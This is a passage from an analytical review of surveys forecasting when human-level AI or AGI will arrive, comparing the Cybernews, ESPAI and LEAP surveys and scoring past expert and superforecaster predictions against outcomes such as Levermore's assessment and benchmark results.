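The earliest dates come from a poll by Cybernews, an online technology publication. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports that 103 researchers answered online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it. The first two groups make up 46.6%, so the median answer is three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031.

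Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. This definition covers far less than every occupation, and a researcher could reasonably decide that existing chatbots already meet it. The 22.3% figure therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of researchers believe machines can replace all office workers.

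Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Although 23 people said AGI exists, only 20 said current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three thought AGI exists without being sure that current methods can produce it. Of the 103 people who took part, 54 said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 68 said it exists or will within five years, so at least 19 gave both answers. Those two answers are consistent for anyone who expects a breakthrough soon, but their dates then depend on an event that is especially hard to predict.

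Even if the 103 respondents had been a random sample, the true share who think AGI exists could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. Cybernews surveyed people who had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints, so a person with one unreviewed paper could qualify. That is a much broader group than authors at six leading venues.

The Cybernews and ESPAI respondents also differed on policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the Cybernews respondents favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, whereas 34% of the 2024 ESPAI respondents preferred a slower pace. The surveys asked different questions, and much happened in the 22 months between them. But Cybernews may also have attracted more people who were already alarmed, and who might be unusually inclined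 to think AGI is close.

### Whether the dates still cluster thirty years out

The next table lists the main surveys since 2012 that give a date. It counts the years away from the time of the fieldwork.

| Fieldwork | Group | Milestone | 50% year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom, all four groups | Machines match a typical human in most professions | 2040 | 27 |
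| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | Same | 2050 | 37 |
| 2016 | ESPAI | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| 2016 | ESPAI | FAOL | 2138 | 122 |
| 2017 | Walsh, two groups of experts | HLMI | 2061 and 2065 | 44 and 48 |
| 2017 | Walsh, readers of a news article | HLMI | 2039 | 22 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | ESPAI | HLMI | 2060 | 38 |
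| 2022 | ESPAI | FAOL | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | ESPAI | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| 2023 | ESPAI | FAOL | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | ESPAI | HLMI | 2042 | 18 |
| 2024 | ESPAI | FAOL | 2098 | 74 |
| 2026 | LEAP experts | Panelists agree that AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |
| 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Same | 2047 | 21 |
| 2026 | Cybernews | AGI, loosely defined | 2029–2031 | 3–5 |

The ESPAI figures come from averaging respondents' probability curves, while most of the others are medians of individual answers. The Cybernews year is the median bracket, because respondents chose a period and gave no probabilities.

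The average wait is almost exactly thirty years, using one expert figure from each survey and leaving out FAOL. The individual figures range from about four years to more than forty-five, and only Müller and Bostrom's 27 years is within five years of the average.

In the ESPAI, the year by which researchers give human-level AI a 50% chance moved 19 years earlier in the eight years after 2016, so the wait fell from 45 years to 18. If researchers always expected human-level AI in thirty years, that date would have moved eight years later. The dates cluster somewhat better around the middle of the century than around a constant thirty-year wait. Every expert figure for HLMI or AGI in the table is between 2040 and 2065, except the one from Cybernews. Thirty years from 2026 is 2056, which is later than the published date for HLMI or AGI in any of the four most recent surveys listed. The closest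 match is LEAP's expert forecast without its condition, about 2057.

### Separating wording, time and group

Most pairs of surveys in the table differ in respondents, definitions and dates all at once. A few differ mainly in one of these.

Question wording affects the dates most. In the 2024 ESPAI, people from the same pool, asked in the same month, gave a date for FAOL 56 years later than for HLMI. All the changes over time in the table's HLMI dates are much smaller. Between 2016 and 2024, the HLMI date moved 19 years, with the same definition and similar respondents.

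Differences between groups are less consistent. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same weeks, and their dates were only three years apart. The dates from Müller and Bostrom's AGI participants and most-cited researchers were ten years apart, and in 2016 the dates from respondents who had studied in Asia and in North America were 44 years apart. Expertise or forecasting skill thus seems to be a weaker guide to someone's date than where they studied was in 2016. But the gap between Asia and North America was much smaller in later surveys, and LEAP's condition may have narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters by removing the latest dates.

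Comparisons with the public depend on how the pollsters found their non-experts. Walsh's non-expert readers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more than twenty years before his experts did. In LEAP, by contrast, Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, when asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, superforecasters gave a median year of 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

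LEAP and Cybernews differ by about twenty years, the widest gap among the 2026 surveys in the table. They took place only five months apart, so new developments in AI are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Cybernews used a looser definition and also recruited its respondents differently, and the published answers aren't enough to tell how much each difference contributed. Finding out would require giving a random half of each group the other survey's definition.

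## How earlier survey forecasts have turned out

Most of the surveys' dates for human-level AI are still in the future, so nobody can yet tell which group or question wording produced the most accurate ones. But AI Impacts also asked respondents to predict when AI would manage narrower tasks, and some of those dates have passed. The 2016 respondents did fairly well overall, though they expected progress in language and code too late and progress in games and robotics too early.

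### When a task counts as done

In the ESPAI, a task is "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any lab wants to. A task can therefore be feasible even if no system has done it. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts for the research group Rethink Priorities, therefore allowed a year for labs to build the systems. He checked which tasks some publicly known system had done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, and compared the result with what respondents had expected to be feasible within five and a half years.

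The table below follows a similar rule. A task is done if a public system meets the survey's full description of it, and late if no system has done so by the end of the year after the forecast year. The 2016 forecasts are the years in which the aggregate forecast in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reaches 50%. The payment site task comes from the 2023 survey.

| Task | 50% year | Levermore's verdict, February 2023 | Position in October 2026 |
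|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Done | About on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a store employee | 2022 | Not done | Late |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2024 | Done | Early |
| Translate like a fluent but untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Not done | Probably about on time |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | Not done | Probably early |
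| Do a truck driver's whole job | 2027 | Not assessed | Not yet due |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 | Not assessed | Not yet due, probably early |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they had | 2034 | Not done | Not yet due |

The entries marked "probably" are judgments, because nobody seems to have published a check of these tasks against the survey's wording since Levermore's.

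Respondents to the Go question estimated when a program would win after playing only as many games as a top player has. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, two months before the survey began, but it did not meet that condition. It had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life. The program in the forecast would have to learn from about one two-thousandth as many games as AlphaGo.

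The school essay is harder to classify. It had to get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, and Levermore marked it as not done three months after ChatGPT's release. In 2016, plagiarism detectors mainly looked for copied text, so a chatbot's essay could easily pass them. Software that looks for machine-written text became common only after ChatGPT. Judged by 2016 detectors, the task was probably feasible around 2023. The translation task set a fairly low standard of quality but covered most types of text and most popular languages. Levermore marked it as not done shortly before GPT-4's release, and chatbots have improved a great deal since, so the forecast of 2024 was probably about right.

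For the payment site, a system has to build the whole site from specifications, including secure payments, without further human input. The available evidence is indirect. In May 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours with an 80% success rate. A programmer might need roughly that long to build a small site that relies on an existing payment service, and much longer to build a robust one.

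The truck-driving milestone may well arrive later than forecast. Companies have started to run some trucks without drivers, but the milestone requires machines to do the job better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 and 2023, respondents gave later dates than in 2016 for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons. Grace and colleagues also report that the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later. Part of this shift is automatic, because respondents can only give a number of years from the day they answer. A task whose 2016 date had already passed was bound to get a later one, even if a machine had done it. Poker, for example, could only move from 2020 to 2023 or later.

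### Ten tasks out of 32

Levermore judged that machines had done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. From the probabilities in the survey, he estimated that respondents had expected about nine. His verdicts can be grouped by the chance that the median respondent gave each task:

| Chance given for the first 5.5 years | Tasks | Done |
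|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The share of tasks that machines did rises with the forecast chance about as it should, but the exceptions follow a clear pattern. Machines did six tasks that had been given a chance below 50%: writing Python code, transcribing speech, answering two kinds of question, explaining a program's moves in games, and making a video of a scene from a new angle. Respondents had put all six about ten years away. Machines failed to do four tasks that had been given a chance of at least 50%: playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes, and folding laundry.

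To score the forecasts, Levermore used the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/32) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the chance given to task i, and oᵢ is 1 if a machine did it and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The median respondent got 0.21. This is only a modest success, because someone who had known that 10 of the 32 tasks would be done, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and scored about 0.21 too.

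Respondents seemed to know something about which tasks were easier. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. He tried only one shuffle, and by his scoring rule the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27, so his result overstates the respondents' advantage. But he also rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which made their score worse. About 70% of their total penalty comes from the six early tasks, which he scored as 10% forecasts.

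He also tested whether they had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. The score worsened to about 0.27 when he multiplied every wait by 1.5, and to 0.29 when he divided every wait by 1.5. The test is rough, because five of the eight tasks with at least a 50% chance had their 50% date within half a year of the cut-off, and even a small delay would have turned them into 10% forecasts.

The summer of 2026 was a better time to score the survey, because respondents had expected 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years and half of the respondents had been asked for their probabilities at exactly ten years. Their answers could help show whether naming years or naming probabilities produces better forecasts. Of ten tasks that Levermore sampled, naming years gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. No scoring at the ten-year mark seems to have appeared by October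 2026. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's weaknesses.

### Experts against superforecasters

Forecasters have erred more consistently on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Four of the questions with known outcomes were about how well AI systems would do on benchmarks. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

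| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Experts may have come closer only because they are more hopeful about technology in their own fields. In the same tournament, they also expected more progress than superforecasters in green technology, and there they were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Over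 all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. This supports the surveys' practice of combining answers, but it doesn't show that the combined date is accurate.

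More recent forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, LEAP's panelists predicted the best score AI models would get on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

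The conclusion is probably right, but the test is small, as a commenter on the Institute's post noted. It has 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% is about two problems, so the forecasts for 2026 and 2030 differ by three problems. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The panelists also disagreed, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

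In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the best model completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview.

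This forecast can't be scored until the end of the year, but it already looks low. An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December would mean a doubling about every seven months. If the horizon kept growing at that rate from the Mythos result, it would reach six to seven hours by the end of 2026. The experts would be right only if progress after May were very slow. Their forecast was almost identical to the superforecasters', so this question barely distinguishes the two groups.

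### From short-term misses to distant dates

If experts keep underestimating AI on questions that can be checked, their dates for human-level AI may also be too late. If the waits predicted in the 2024 ESPAI were 1.5 times too long, the date for HLMI would move from 2042 to about 2036, and the date for FAOL from 2098 to about 2074.

The record doesn't justify moving every forecast earlier. The benchmark forecasts that proved too late all concern text, code or mathematics, where language models have improved quickly, while some of the 2016 forecasts for games and robotics were too early. Benchmark scores can also overstate what a system can do. According to the RAND review, developers optimize for popular benchmarks, and test questions have turned up in training data.

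High-level machine intelligence has a further requirement that no single benchmark has. It arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, …),

where each T is the date at which machines master one task. Even if 99 tasks out of 100 arrive decades early, the date of HLMI does not move unless the hundredth does too.

The 2016 respondents may have been wrong about the order in which AI would master different tasks. They expected machines to fold laundry by 2022 but to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest, only by 2050. The laundry forecast was too early, while AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The Olympiad is a different contest, for school students, but the result makes 2050 look decades too late. By 2023, respondents expected AI to succeed at the Putnam within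 ten years.

In the 2023 survey, respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs as the last that machines would take over. If they were right, rapid progress in code and mathematics is a strong reason to expect HLMI earlier than they said. But if physical work is the last obstacle, they were too optimistic about tasks like laundry, and HLMI could come later than they said even though they underestimated progress on everything else. LEAP's AGI milestone leaves out physical tasks, so the recent misses are better evidence that forecasters expect that milestone too late.

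The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in its tournament between accuracy on the questions with known outcomes and beliefs about the risks facing humanity by 2100. Short-term records are therefore little help in choosing whose long-term views on those risks to adopt. The institute did not make the same comparison for dates of AGI. More questions from the tournament come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%.

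Only one median date for human-level AI from these surveys has passed, the 1972 poll's date of 2022. No computer then had the general intelligence of an adult, so the median respondent was too optimistic, the opposite of the recent error. But one missed date is weak evidence about the method, since an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. The dates for a 10% chance are even weaker evidence. HLMI did not arrive by 2025, but respondents in 2016 had given it only a 10% chance of doing so.

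Forecasts about understanding have almost no track record. The closest example is the 2016 forecast that machines would be able to explain their game moves to a layman by 2026, which Levermore counted as achieved in 2023. The forecast about AI systems' true reasons can't be checked before 2028.
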